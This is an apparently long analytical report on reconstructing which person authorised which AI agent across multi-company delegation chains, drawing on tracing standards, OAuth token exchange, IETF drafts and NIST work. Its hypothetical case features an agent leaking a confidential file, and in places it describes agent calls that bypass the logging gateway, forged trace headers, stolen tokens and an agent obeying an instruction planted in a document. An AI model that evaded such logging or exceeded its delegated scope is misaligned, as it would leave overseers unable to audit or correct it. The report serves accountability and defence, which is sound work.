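The survey ran online in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026). Strata paid for it and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the data. Strata sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, so it benefits when companies worry about the survey's subject. This is a reason to look for a second source before relying on the exact number, though it does not make the answers false.

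The respondents were also describing their own organisations, of which 40% had agents in production at the time. "All environments" most naturally means a company's own clouds and data centres. A respondent at company 1 could truthfully have said yes without being able to name C. The 28% therefore measures how well companies trace agents through their own systems, where they control the accounts and logs. The survey did not measure tracing across several companies, which is presumably rarer.

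### The comparison with subcontractors

People often hire contractors without knowing every subcontractor. A homeowner who orders a kitchen may never learn who cut the worktop, and if it cracks, they complain to the kitchen firm. On this view, the buyer doesn't need to know about C, because the buyer can hold company 1 to what it promised.

There are also good reasons to limit what each participant knows. The O'Reilly article describes a hypothetical payer who asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. The banking agent needs to know only that an authorised bookkeeper sent the request. Telling every participant about every other would spread sensitive information further, and in the supplier case it could reveal the second customer's business to the buyer.

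The comparison holds well when one party accepts responsibility for the outcome, contracts identify who may take part, and the contractor can fix the likely failure. If a certificate is mistranslated, for example, the buyer asks company 1 for a correction, company 1 asks company 2, and company 2 asks company 3. Each deals with a party it already knows, and the buyer gets a corrected report without learning company 3's name. The comparison also holds for a firm that connects agents from a few vendors it has chosen, under contracts that require them to keep logs.

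The leaked file is different because Company 1 cannot undo the leak by writing the report again. The buyer needs to know who holds copies to have them deleted and the public link closed, so the subcontractor's identity matters a great deal.

The speed of delegation between agents further weakens the comparison. A kitchen firm normally has an invoice from the worktop cutter and employees who remember the order. B may have picked C within seconds, with no employee involved and no contract naming company 3. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents, treats delegation as a contractual relation but notes that, unlike legal contracts, delegation chains are "runtime artifacts", which software evaluates while the agents act. Once the job ends, company 1 may have no document to consult, even if it is willing to help.

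A buyer could recover some of the protection of a contract by setting limits beforehand. *Overlaying Governance* describes delegations that expire, need the approval of several principals, or may extend only a fixed number of steps. With a limit of two steps, counting the buyer's request to A as the first, A could delegate to B, but B could not delegate to C. The buyer could set this limit without seeing the structure, but would need records from company 2 to check whether B had kept to it.

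## Traces, logs and delegation identifiers

Engineers use distributed tracing to follow one request through many programs, mostly to find faults and slow steps. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, lets tracing tools from different suppliers recognise the same request. If all four companies in the supplier case followed the standard and shared their records, an investigator could follow the buyer's job from A to the storage tool T, but might still be unable to tell which of C's actions were for the buyer and which were for the second customer. Separating them requires a label for the delegation itself, which current tracing standards can carry but do not define.

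### Traces and spans

A trace is the linked record of one computation across services, and a span is one step in it. Each span has its own identifier and, unless it starts the trace, the identifier of its parent, the step that led to it. According to *Context propagation*, a guide from the open-source tracing project OpenTelemetry, the calling service adds the trace identifier and its own span identifier to the request. The receiving service then opens a new span in the same trace and stores the caller's span as the parent.

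Under the W3C standard, both identifiers travel in a header named `traceparent`:

```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The opening "00" is the version. The next 32 characters identify the trace, and the 16 after them identify the caller's span. The final "01" signals that the caller may have recorded this step. When B in turn calls C, B's software replaces A's span identifier with its own and keeps the trace identifier. With shortened, invented identifiers, one stretch of the buyer's job would look like this:

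```
Trace 4bf9
    span 01   A plans the report            no parent
    span 02   A sends a request to B        parent 01
    span 03   B gathers supplier data       parent 02
    span 04   B sends documents to C        parent 03
    span 05   C translates the documents    parent 04
    span 06   C saves files in T            parent 05
```

No company starts with this list, so somebody has to collect the spans from every company and join them. The header that reaches C contains the trace identifier and span 04, but nothing about A or the buyer, and W3C forbids tracing vendors from putting personal information in it. An investigator who knows the identifier 4bf9 can ask each company for everything recorded under it. This is much more reliable than comparing times, but the investigator still has to find out which companies to ask.

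A companion header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries from different tracing products. It does not preserve the route either, because each product overwrites its earlier position if the request comes back.

Spans can also be missing. Recording every request uses too many resources under heavy load, so tracing tools often keep only a sample, such as one trace in a hundred. If three companies each sampled at that rate and chose independently, all three would keep the same trace about once in a million. The "01" at the end of the header can help them keep the same traces by signaling that company 1 is recording. The standard recommends that the other companies respect this signal, but they may still record less. An investigator who finds no span for an upload by C therefore cannot conclude that C uploaded nothing.

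### Baggage and shared field names

Tracing tools can send further information in "baggage", a separate header of freely chosen names and values. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* proposes using baggage in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in data centres. The baggage would carry one identifier for the user who delegated authority and another for the agent at work. In C's log, the user identifier would distinguish the buyer's uploads from the second customer's, but it would not distinguish between two jobs the buyer had started on the same afternoon.

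Baggage is also easy to alter and leak. OpenTelemetry warns that it has no built-in integrity checks and that automatic tracing software includes it in most outgoing requests, even those to other companies' services.

To combine records from several companies, an investigator also needs to know what their fields mean. OpenTelemetry publishes lists of common names, which it calls semantic conventions. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. Their fields include the agent's identifier, name and version, and an invocation can also carry a conversation identifier. An invocation span has the type CLIENT if the agent runs as a remote service and INTERNAL if it runs in the same process as its caller. In company 1's records, A's call to B would therefore have a different type from its call to A1.

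OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists fields for tool calls under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), including the method and the protocol version. The protocol specifies that trace information travels in a metadata field of the request named `_meta`. A software package documented at pkg.go.dev (2026) uses this field to join the client's and server's spans into one trace. Company 4 could then group C's five uploads by their trace identifier, even though MCP no longer has sessions.

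Sources disagree on whether the agent conventions are finished. Business Tech Navigator, a technology website, presents them as a released standard. OpenTelemetry's page on agent spans gives their status as "Development" and mentions a stable version only as a future step. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August this repository was still labeled Development and had no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the move. In October, Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, still described the conventions as unstable. OpenTelemetry's status label deserves more weight than Business Tech Navigator's summary, and the June move may have caused the confusion.

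This instability makes old records harder to search. Fngi notes that different tools may use different names for the same thing, so a search for one name can miss data without producing an error. For example, according to the version history in Greptime (2026), version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. The sample traces in the Kubernetes proposal still use the old name.

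An agent framework also produces no spans until someone adds tracing to it. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes substantial engineering time for every new framework. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the result.

### Where a trace breaks

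Traces tend to break where a request passes from one company to another, often on purpose. OpenTelemetry cautions that a company might want to ignore trace headers from outsiders, because an attacker can forge them, and to withhold its own, because they can reveal how its systems work. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* is firmer about incoming headers, stating that a service should not accept them from clients outside its trust boundary and that a firewall can drop them. A2A's guidance, by contrast, recommends passing shared identifiers on.

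The W3C standard allows a service to restart a trace for privacy but recommends that vendors keep restarts to a minimum. According to the standard, if a public service continues every trace it receives, a hostile caller can flood it with recording work, run up its bill with a tracing supplier, or reuse trace identifiers until the records become useless.

If companies 2 and 3 both follow the cautious advice, the single trace becomes three:

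```
Trace 4bf9    A plans the report -> A sends a request to B
Trace 91c2    B gathers supplier data -> B sends documents to C
Trace e07a    C translates the documents -> C saves files in T
```

Each piece is correct, but nothing in the headers connects them. Company 2 could keep the link by logging the incoming identifier 4bf9 as an unverified note before starting its own trace. Company 1 would still have no influence over company 2's tracing.

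IBM documents a gateway for MCP traffic that lets the company running it keep baggage on its internal spans while still sending `traceparent` to outside tools. T would then receive the trace identifier but not the buyer's name, so an investigator could match T's records with C's without company 4 learning anything about the customer.

A matching trace identifier suggests that a request belongs to the buyer's job but doesn't prove it. The header has no signature, so any program that has seen 4bf9 can put it in its own requests.

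### Six events and two customers

If every company had kept the trace intact, the investigator would have the execution graph, which shows what caused what, but would still need to know under which delegation each action took place. Mishra and Sharad prove that the investigator cannot, in general, work this out from the log.

In slightly simplified notation, let E be the recorded events, L the causal links between them, and *a* the details stored with each event, such as the time, the agent and the action. Let D be the delegations and R the assignment of events to delegations. The log contains E, L and *a*, but not R. The proposition is that if *a* does not encode which delegation an event belongs to, two different assignments, R and R′, can produce the same log.

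The proof uses a log with at least two events and two delegations, d1 and d2, and two different groups of events, S and S′, each containing at least one event but not all of them. R assigns the events in S to d1 and the rest to d2, and R′ does the same with S′. Since S and S′ differ, so do R and R′. But E, L and *a* do not depend on the assignment, so both cases produce the same log. No method that works only from this log can give the right answer in both cases.

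Consider six events from C's log, without any detail that would identify a customer:

```
e1   14:02   C receives documents from B
e2   14:03   C receives documents from B
e3   14:05   C saves a file in T
e4   14:05   C saves a file in T
e5   14:06   C saves a file in T
e6   14:07   C creates a public link in T
```

If each of the six events belongs to one of the two customers, there are 2^6 = 64 possible assignments. The investigator knows that C worked for both customers, which rules out the two assignments that give all six events to the same one and leaves 62. C created the public link for the buyer in 31 of these and for the second customer in the other 31, and nothing in the log makes either more likely.

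The number grows if an event can belong to both customers, for example when C uploads their files in one batch. Each event then has three possibilities, so 3^6 − 2 = 727 assignments involve both customers.

Real logs usually contain more detail, which can rule out some assignments. If company 2's mapping shows that e1 was for the buyer and e2 for the second customer, 16 of the 62 assignments remain. If the file names also show that e3 and e4 contain translations of the buyer's documents and e5 a translation of the second customer's, only the link at e6 is uncertain. If the entry for e6 names the file that C saved at e4, only one assignment remains.

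The proposition assumes that no detail encodes the delegation. These details do, at least indirectly, so they don't contradict it. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the proof rules out a method that works on every log but does not show how often real logs are this uninformative. For example, file names might settle most cases at company 3 but fail when both customers send the same public certificate.

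The paper's main text illustrates the proposition with an example that does not work as printed. The example assigns six events in two traces to jobs, first by trace and then by tool. But one trace contains all the Google Drive events and nothing else, so both rules produce the same assignment. The general proof in the appendix does not use this example, so it is unaffected. In a later example that does work, one agent performs five actions in two tools, with each action in its own trace. Grouping by time gives one job, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five.

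### Why a session number is not enough

Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why putting a session or task number on every event fails to track delegation. First, one delegation can produce separate sessions in different systems. The buyer's job, for example, produces b-71 at company 2 and c-08 at company 3. Second, retries can open further sessions under the same delegation. Third, a flat number does not show that one piece of work came from another, so a search for b-71 will not find c-08.

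A session can also be too broad. If B keeps one connection to C open all day and company 3 treats that connection as one session, the buyer's documents and the second customer's will have the same session number.

Trace identifiers can partly solve the problem with retries. The Kubernetes proposal recommends using one trace identifier for all attempts at the same step, even if the agent changes the wording or the tool between attempts. But a retry that no longer has the original header, such as B's delayed download, starts a new trace. A delegation identifier would have to outlast both the session and the trace.

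### Delegation identifiers and the gateway

A delegation identifier is a label, attached when an agent acts, that shows which delegation it acted under. Mishra and Sharad propose an event format, the Common Information Model, with seven required fields: the time, an event identifier, the delegation identifier, the user who originally delegated the authority, the agent, the tool and the type of action. The basic types of action are read, write, share and invoke, so "create link" in one storage tool and "add collaborator" in another both count as sharing. Optional fields cover the file, its sensitivity, whether the action crossed the organisation's boundary, and any trace identifiers. The format does not include the text of prompts or documents.

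Each delegation can also point to its parent, the delegation that it came from. With invented identifiers added, the authority graph of the supplier case looks like this:

```
d-1   Buyer delegates the report to A
    d-2   A delegates data gathering to B
        d-3   B delegates translation to C
    d-4   A delegates drafting to A1
d-7   Second customer delegates another job to B
    d-8   B delegates translation to C
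```

The record of event e6 could then contain these values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:07 |
| Delegation | d-3 |
| Parent delegation | d-2 |
| Original user | buyer |
| Agent | C |
| Tool | T |
| Action | share |
| Direction | external |
| Sensitivity | confidential |

To find out whether the buyer's job made anything public, the investigator selects d-1 and every delegation below it and searches them for external sharing. The search finds e6 without comparing times and leaves out whatever C did under d-8.

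The format's parent field is optional, although the paper requires that a delegation can be traced to its descendants. A company that fills in only the required fields could record d-3 without its connection to d-1, unless C's work inherits the buyer's original identifier. The format also allows only one delegation identifier per event. If C uploads both customers' files in one batch, company 3 has to write two records for the upload or stop batching.

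The identifiers are attached by a gateway, which is software on the path between an agent and its tools, for example a proxy that forwards network traffic or a library inside the agent's program. When C calls T, company 3's gateway intercepts the call, links it to a delegation and an authenticated user, translates the tool's name for the operation into one of the common action types, and writes the record. The gateway follows fixed rules and does not need to read the documents.

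OpenTelemetry's baggage could already carry a delegation identifier, but Mishra and Sharad argue that somebody must also decide who may create an identifier and how it relates to its parent. Otherwise C's own software could write any identifier and make its actions look like part of the second customer's job. Their gateway therefore creates or checks the identifier itself. It treats labels supplied by the agent as unverified hints and gives priority to what it has observed. If one delegation identifier appears with two different users, the records show an integrity violation.

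When the gateway detects an action but finds no delegation for it, it writes a record with the state "unknown". In ordinary logs, a missing delegation identifier could mean that an employee of company 3 created the public link by hand, or that C created it and the software lost the label. An investigator can see from an "unknown" record that an action took place with no known delegation behind it, but not which of these explanations is correct.

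The same records could show when a job starts to exceed its original scope. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales, and the agent then reads a table of employees' pay and shares details in a large chat channel. Software could flag the first use of a new kind of file, or the first act of sharing, if no new approval came before it. In the supplier case, this rule might flag e6. The paper sketches such a detector but does not test its accuracy.

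### What the experiments measured

Mishra and Sharad tested their approach mainly in a simulation with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents, a million files and three to seven tools. In it, 10% to 40% of users had at least two delegations running at once, and 60% to 80% of events carried trace identifiers. These settings make the simulation a stress test, and the paper does not present them as typical of real companies.

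The simulation ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then combines the results. In the second, the multi-agent workflow, agents start other agents and delegate work to them. In the third, the retry workflow, agents fail, backtrack and try again.

Three methods for regrouping the events did not use delegation identifiers. The first used trace identifiers, or session numbers where those were missing. The second grouped events that occurred close together in time, using whichever window of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes worked best. The third, a hybrid, combined traces and sessions with time, user, agent and tool, and it stands in for what security teams do now.

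Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the records, so 1 is the best score. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method placed in the right group. The last column gives recall at the 5th percentile, which shows how the method did on the delegations it handled worst.

| Workflow | Method | Median ambiguity | Median recall | 5th-percentile recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parallel reads | Traces | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
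| Parallel reads | Time window | 169 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Parallel reads | Hybrid | 1,543 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | Traces | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Multi-agent | Time window | 10,856 | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | Hybrid | 107,718 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries | Traces | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Retries | Time window | 130 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Retries | Hybrid | 1,107 | 1 | 1 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which its running text contradicts in two places. The text attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid method, but the table attributes both to the time window. The difference affects the conclusions, because on the table's figures the trace method does not collapse in the multi-agent workflow, and the hybrid method never misses part of a delegation at either reported point.

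With parallel reads, the trace method typically recovers only 6% of a delegation's events, because those events fall into a median of 35 causally separate pieces. With retries, the median is 55 pieces. Grouping by trace worked much better in the multi-agent workflow, where each delegation happened to form one connected trace. The trace method's ambiguity of 1 means only that it produces a single grouping, which can still be wrong.

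The hybrid method's perfect recall is also limited evidence of accuracy, because recall does not penalise a method for including too much. Suppose that four of C's six events belong to the buyer. A method that groups all six together finds all four and scores 1, although a third of its group belongs to the second customer. Precision, the share of a group that belongs there, would reveal this, but the paper does not report it. Very high ambiguity with perfect recall is what one would expect from a method that merges events too freely. An investigator who relied on such a group could blame the buyer's job for a leak that came from the second customer's job.

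The ambiguity figures must measure something narrower than the number of assignments that fit the log, and Mishra and Sharad do not explain how they calculated them. Under the proof's counting method, two delegations and just 20 events would allow more than a million assignments, yet the highest median in the table is 107,718. The figures also differ between methods that received the same records. They can support a rough comparison between the methods but not an estimate of how uncertain a real investigation would be.

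With delegation identifiers, ambiguity and recall are both exactly 1. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this holds by construction, and only for events that the gateway covers. The simulation took both the labels and the correct answers from the gateway, so they had to match. The experiment measures how badly the other methods do, but doesn't test whether a gateway would attach the right label in a working company, where software has faults and people misconfigure it.

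A smaller test with real tool calls measured the overhead by running each workflow 50 times on one local system, which produced about 70,000 events. Delegation identifiers and the other new fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical tool call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. This delay hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for a language model, but storage could matter more. The simulation assumed volumes from 200,000 delegations a day with 20 events each to 2 million with 500 each, at which the new fields would add between 1 and 247 gigabytes a day. The paper predicts that overhead will rise in production.

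Searches with delegation identifiers were simpler to write than those without them, but took about as long to run. By the paper's count, a typical question needed 5 to 14 steps of matching and conversion without the identifiers and 1 to 3 with them. This count does not measure how long human analysts took or how many mistakes they made.

### Actions that bypass the gateway

The gateway records only what passes through it. If C's software also holds a key to T and calls T directly, the gateway writes nothing, not even an "unknown" record. The same applies if C sends a difficult passage to an agent at a fifth company over a connection that company 3 never routed through the gateway.

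With partial coverage, a complete reconstruction quickly becomes unlikely as the number of calls grows. In the simulation, each tool call had an 80% chance of going through the gateway. If the calls are independent, the chance that all 20 calls of a short job go through it is 0.8^20, or about 1%. At the 95% coverage of the smaller test, the chance is still only 36%. A system with a recall of 1 on covered events can therefore still miss the call that made the file public.

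Mishra and Sharad argue that a bypass leaves a detectable gap. A company can keep a list of the tools its agents are supposed to use, and if T is on the list but has no records during C's job, the investigator knows to check T. This works when C avoids the gateway for all its calls to T. If C sends four uploads through the gateway and one around it, T still appears in the records, so there is no obvious gap. There is also no gap if nobody put the tool on the list.

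How much a company can rely on its records depends on where it puts the gateway. A library inside the agent's program is easy to install, but other code in the program can bypass it. A separate proxy is more reliable if the network blocks every other route out, because a missing record then suggests that no call took place, at least within that network. The tool's operator can also write the records. If company 4 built this into T, it would record every upload, including those that bypass company 3's gateway, but C would have to pass on the delegation identifier.

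A person with legitimate access could also stay within the gateway and split up the work. The paper describes an insider who creates ten delegations, each to read one sensitive document, and an eleventh to share the results. Each delegation looks harmless on its own. Searching by user instead of by delegation would show them together, and a burst of short delegations could itself prompt a closer look.

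Neither the simulation nor the smaller test included gateways run by different companies. In the supplier case, company 3 would receive the parent identifier d-2 from company 2 and have to trust that company 1 had issued it. Company 3 would also have to fill in the required field for the original user, whose identity company 2 may have good reason to withhold. A pseudonym could protect the buyer's name, but company 3 would still need a signed delegation credential, or an equivalent, to check that the pseudonym and the parent delegation were genuine.

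## Agent identities and delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a signed token that records who may act for whom and within what limits. In the supplier case, company 3 could use one to check that B's translation request traces back to a job the buyer set. The credential has to name the parties, and an agent is harder to name than a person or company.

### What it takes to name an agent

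C consists of a language model, the instructions and tools that company 3 has added, and one or more running copies, or instances. The model stays the same until its developer retrains it. Company 3 can change C's instructions at any time, and an instance may exist for only a few minutes. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, treats these parts as separate identities and puts the authority that an agent receives from a person or organisation in its own category.

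Suppose T's log recorded just one fact about whoever created the public link:

| Only record | What the investigator learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which language model was behind the action | The company, the instance and the customer |
| Instance | Which running copy acted, if somebody can look up its number | Who issued the number, and for whom the copy worked |
| Operator | Which company to ask | Which of its agents acted, and for which customer |
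| Principal | Whose job led to the link | Whether A, B or C created it |

The operator and the instance are the most useful pair to know, because the investigator then knows whom to ask and what to ask for. If Company 3 still has its records, they might show the model and the principal. Knowing only the model is nearly useless, since many companies build agents on the same one.

A short-lived sub-agent may have no lasting name. Company 1 might start A1 at 14:10 and delete it at 14:14 without giving it an account or an Agent Card. It could name A1 using SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software. The issuing software checks properties of the process, such as its cloud account and program image, and gives it a short-lived certificate. After A1 is deleted, only someone with the issuer's records can tell what the name referred to. A name that lasts for one task also doesn't link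 A1 to earlier copies that may have mishandled files, so company 1 would need to record a lasting name for the configuration as well.

Many organisations do not yet give agents their own identities. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

### A token for each handoff

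OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for letting one service use another on a person's behalf, as when a calendar app reads flight bookings from an airline. The person approves the access, and an authorization server issues a token that the app presents to the airline. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets a service trade a token it has received for a new one that works at the next service.

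If all four companies accepted tokens from one authorization server, the supplier job could run as follows:

1. The buyer logs in, and the server issues a token for use at A. The buyer is its subject, the party on whose behalf the work takes place.
2. To call B, A sends the server this token together with a credential of its own. The server checks both and issues a token for use at B. The buyer is still the subject, and A is now the actor, the party that acts for the subject.
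3. B makes the same kind of exchange to call C. In the new token B is the actor and A is a prior actor.
4. C makes one more exchange to use T.

The token that reaches T would then contain roughly this, with invented names and a readable time:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "T",
  "sub": "buyer",
  "exp": "14:15",
  "scope": "save-file",
  "act": {
    "sub": "C",
    "act": {
      "sub": "B",
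      "act": { "sub": "A" }
    }
  }
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the subject, the expiry time and the permission. Under "act", the outermost name is the current actor and the innermost is the earliest. Company 4 normally sees only C. If it kept this token, it would have a record of the whole delegation chain from T back to the buyer.

### How much weight the earlier actors carry

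The standard makes the earlier names "informational only". A service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. T can refuse the upload because of C, but not because A or B appears further down. An investigator can still use the earlier names as leads, but a wrong name could go unnoticed for a long time because no access decision depends on it.

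The standard also does not guarantee that a token will name both a subject and an actor, because the authorization server decides whether to include both. If A sends the buyer's token without a credential of its own, B cannot distinguish A from the buyer, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. Under the standard, companies should include only necessary data, so a token may identify the buyer by a pseudonym. If B exchanges a token that it obtained through an earlier exchange, B's name may appear twice. The standard does not specify whether the server should keep both entries, so an investigator could mistake the repetition for another handoff.

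Each exchange is a one-time event and does not tightly link the new token to the old one. If the buyer cancels A's token at 14:03, C's token for T may keep working until 14:15 unless the server passes on the cancellation.

Assuming a shared authorization server is also optimistic. Company 3 may run its own server and have no reason to trust tokens from company 1's. Otsuka and colleagues say this is typical when an agent uses a service in another organisation, and that the service has no prior basis for trusting the issuer and no common scheme for reading the permissions.

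### Drafts for a chain that others can check

Several IETF drafts propose ways to make the list of actors more reliable. Each draft expires after six months unless its authors update it.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that every exchange in a chain can be valid while the path as a whole has no standard form. It proposes a chain identifier that stays the same from the start of a job through every exchange. The buyer's job and the second customer's would then have different identifiers all the way to T, so an investigator could tell C's uploads apart, as long as C used the right token for each.

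The draft offers two grades of evidence. In a "declared" chain, the authorization server attests to the sequence of actors. In a "verified" chain, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and a running value in the token links the proofs. A signed proof from B would make B's step hard to deny. Companies can also choose whether a recipient sees the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor, so T might see only C even though signed proofs exist for A and B. Those proofs can be checked later only if someone keeps them.

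Even a verified chain from the buyer to T can leave out agents. An agent that receives a token joins the chain only when it requests another token for a further service. If C leaked the file without requesting a token for T, it would appear only as the intended recipient of B's token. The chain also leaves out other branches. A delegated drafting to A1 and data gathering to B, but C's token shows only the branch through B, and Prasad and colleagues define no way to discover the other one.

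*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that different kinds of token have no common way to represent an actor. The profile's March text adds a field for the type of actor, which software could use to sort actors automatically. The profile deliberately leaves out a signed history of earlier handoffs. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), would add optional evidence about those handoffs.

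Another draft, AIMS, combines SPIFFE with OAuth and links each agent to its human or organisational owner. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April, its security section still read "TODO Security". The underlying standards are more mature, and the payments company Block already uses them together in production.

### Permissions that can only narrow

Scope attenuation is the rule that each handoff may narrow the permissions but never widen them. If P(X) is the set of actions that agent X may take under the buyer's delegation, then P(C) ⊆ P(B) ⊆ P(A). For example:

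| Agent | Permissions |
|---|---|
| A | Read the working folder, search the web, save private files, write the report |
| B | Read the requirements document, search the web, save private files |
| C | Save private files |

The requirements document is in the working folder, so B's read permission is narrower than A's. None of the permission sets includes creating a public link, and C could not have obtained that permission from B.

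Token exchange permits this narrowing but does not enforce it. Jones and colleagues only suggest limiting a token's scope to protect against abuse. They also point out that a request for several permissions at several targets asks for every permission at every target. If B asks for one token with "read" and "write" permission at both a supplier archive and T, it is requesting all four combinations, including permission to write to the archive.

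An automatic check across companies is even harder. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that others can verify, and services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. Company 2 may call a permission "documents" while company 4 uses "files.save", and software cannot tell whether one permission includes the other.

The rule also applies to one path at a time, but delegations can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues note. B can hold a token from each of its two customers. Each token may be narrower than the one it came from, yet together they let B read both customers' files.

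In the supplier case, attenuation might not have prevented the leak. It limits which services an agent can use, but not what happens to a file the agent already has. Once A attaches the confidential file to its message, B needs no further permission to open it. C may also upload the file through company 3's own account at T, whose permissions never came from the buyer, so a public link created through that account would not violate the rule.

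### A delegation that the user signs

In the token exchange described above, the authorization server's signature is the evidence of the delegation. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user sign it as well. Their design has three tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from an OpenID provider, a service such as Google that handles logins, and identifies the buyer.
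- The agent-ID token identifies A and can describe its abilities, its limits and its relationships to other systems.
- The delegation token, signed by the buyer, refers to the other two, for example through their hashes, and authorises A to act for the buyer.

The delegation token should include its expiry time or the location where a service can check whether the buyer has revoked it. It can also include a summary of the goal and a web address for logs. Company 2 could then check whether the buyer had authorised A, and would know where to record what B did.

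South and colleagues want the limits in a structured form that ordinary software can enforce, because a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different settings. Under their scheme, the buyer might write that A may use the project folder but not the financial files. A language model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the buyer corrects and approves. The prohibitions in the handoffs that Sun and colleagues tested turned into preferences, and this is less likely to happen to such a list as it passes down the chain. However, the model can mistranslate the buyer's instructions, and the buyer may overlook the error. South and colleagues left testing the translation's reliability to future work.

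When A hands a task to B, B would restate A's instructions in a structured form, such as "read the requirements document, no other files". A or the buyer would approve the restatement, which would be saved in the log. B could later return a receipt listing what it did and which resources it used. The investigator could compare the approved limits with the files that A sent.

The design creates a privacy risk because an OpenID provider mediates the logins and could track A across many services. South and colleagues count this as a drawback and suggest using a different pseudonym for each service. But the provider's record might be the investigator's quickest way to find out which services A had used, and pseudonyms would make that record less useful.

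### Permission and action

Suppose the investigator finds C's token in company 4's log, next to the entry for the public link at 14:07. The server's signature proves that the server authorised C to save files in T for the buyer until 14:15, but not that C created the link. The token doesn't cover publishing files, so either T failed to check the token's scope or whoever created the link used another credential.

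Even for an ordinary upload, which the token does cover, the investigator could not be sure who had used the token. An ordinary access token is a "bearer" token, which works for anyone who holds it, including a thief. A standard called DPoP reduces this risk by requiring the client to sign each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. But company 3 may run a hundred copies of C with the same key, and the investigator could not tell from a signature which copy had made the request. Secure hardware can tie a credential to one protected environment, though Otsuka and colleagues warn that operators can replicate such environments across machines.

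Like any signed record, the token stays valid if C follows a malicious instruction in a supplier's document. It also contains no record of what C did, because the server issued it before C used it. T's log may contain a file name and a time, and company 3's log may contain the instruction that led to the upload. The token does not include the exact bytes that C released or company 3's consent to the job, and proving those requires further signatures.

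### Vetting A does not vet B

Some companies now check an agent before they deal with it. Vendors call this "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. Otsuka and colleagues argue that such checks fail once the agent delegates. The buyer's firm might examine A thoroughly, but if A later finds B through a registry, that check did not cover B, or C, which B may pick in turn. B's Agent Card is not independent evidence about B, since company 2 writes it and no outside party has to confirm it.

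Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no deployed protocol can prove, at the third or fourth handoff, which person authorised which agent to do what. They call this the recursive delegation gap. They also cite Gravitee's finding that only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility into communication between agents.

Checking A still has some value if its credentials are narrow, because B then cannot use the buyer's accounts more freely than A could. The authorization server could restrict the chain further by requiring the "may_act" field from RFC 8693, which names who may become the actor for a token's subject. It could then refuse B a token for C. B could still send the documents to C without a token, and no credential would show whether C kept them confidential.

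Otsuka and colleagues think more engineering alone will not close gaps like this one. That seems too pessimistic about proving who authorised whom, since the verified chains in the IETF draft would provide much of that proof with ordinary signatures. The obstacle is persuading four separate companies to adopt them. Their view is more convincing about B's conduct, which nobody can predict by checking A.

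### NIST's questions and its first answers

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for public comment on many of these problems. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. On delegation, they ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle work done "on behalf of" someone else.

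The paper's questions about records are the most relevant to reconstruction. The paper asks how agents can log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to bind each action back to a human authorisation. It also asks how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny an action. It lists existing standards that might help, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, but does not choose a solution.

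The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's listing for a NIST talk. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post based on those comments, takes clearer positions. It recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them, and that short-lived agents have short-lived credentials. It also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because people who receive constant requests start to click "allow" without thinking. A log could show that the buyer approved a handoff to B even though the buyer never read the request.

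NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's current page, announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The practice guide promised in the concept paper has not been published yet. The first phase will focus on agents inside an enterprise, where an organisation has more control over them, and will exclude external agents from untrusted sources. An agent that A finds in a public registry halfway through a job would probably be excluded.

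## Signed records of handoffs between operators

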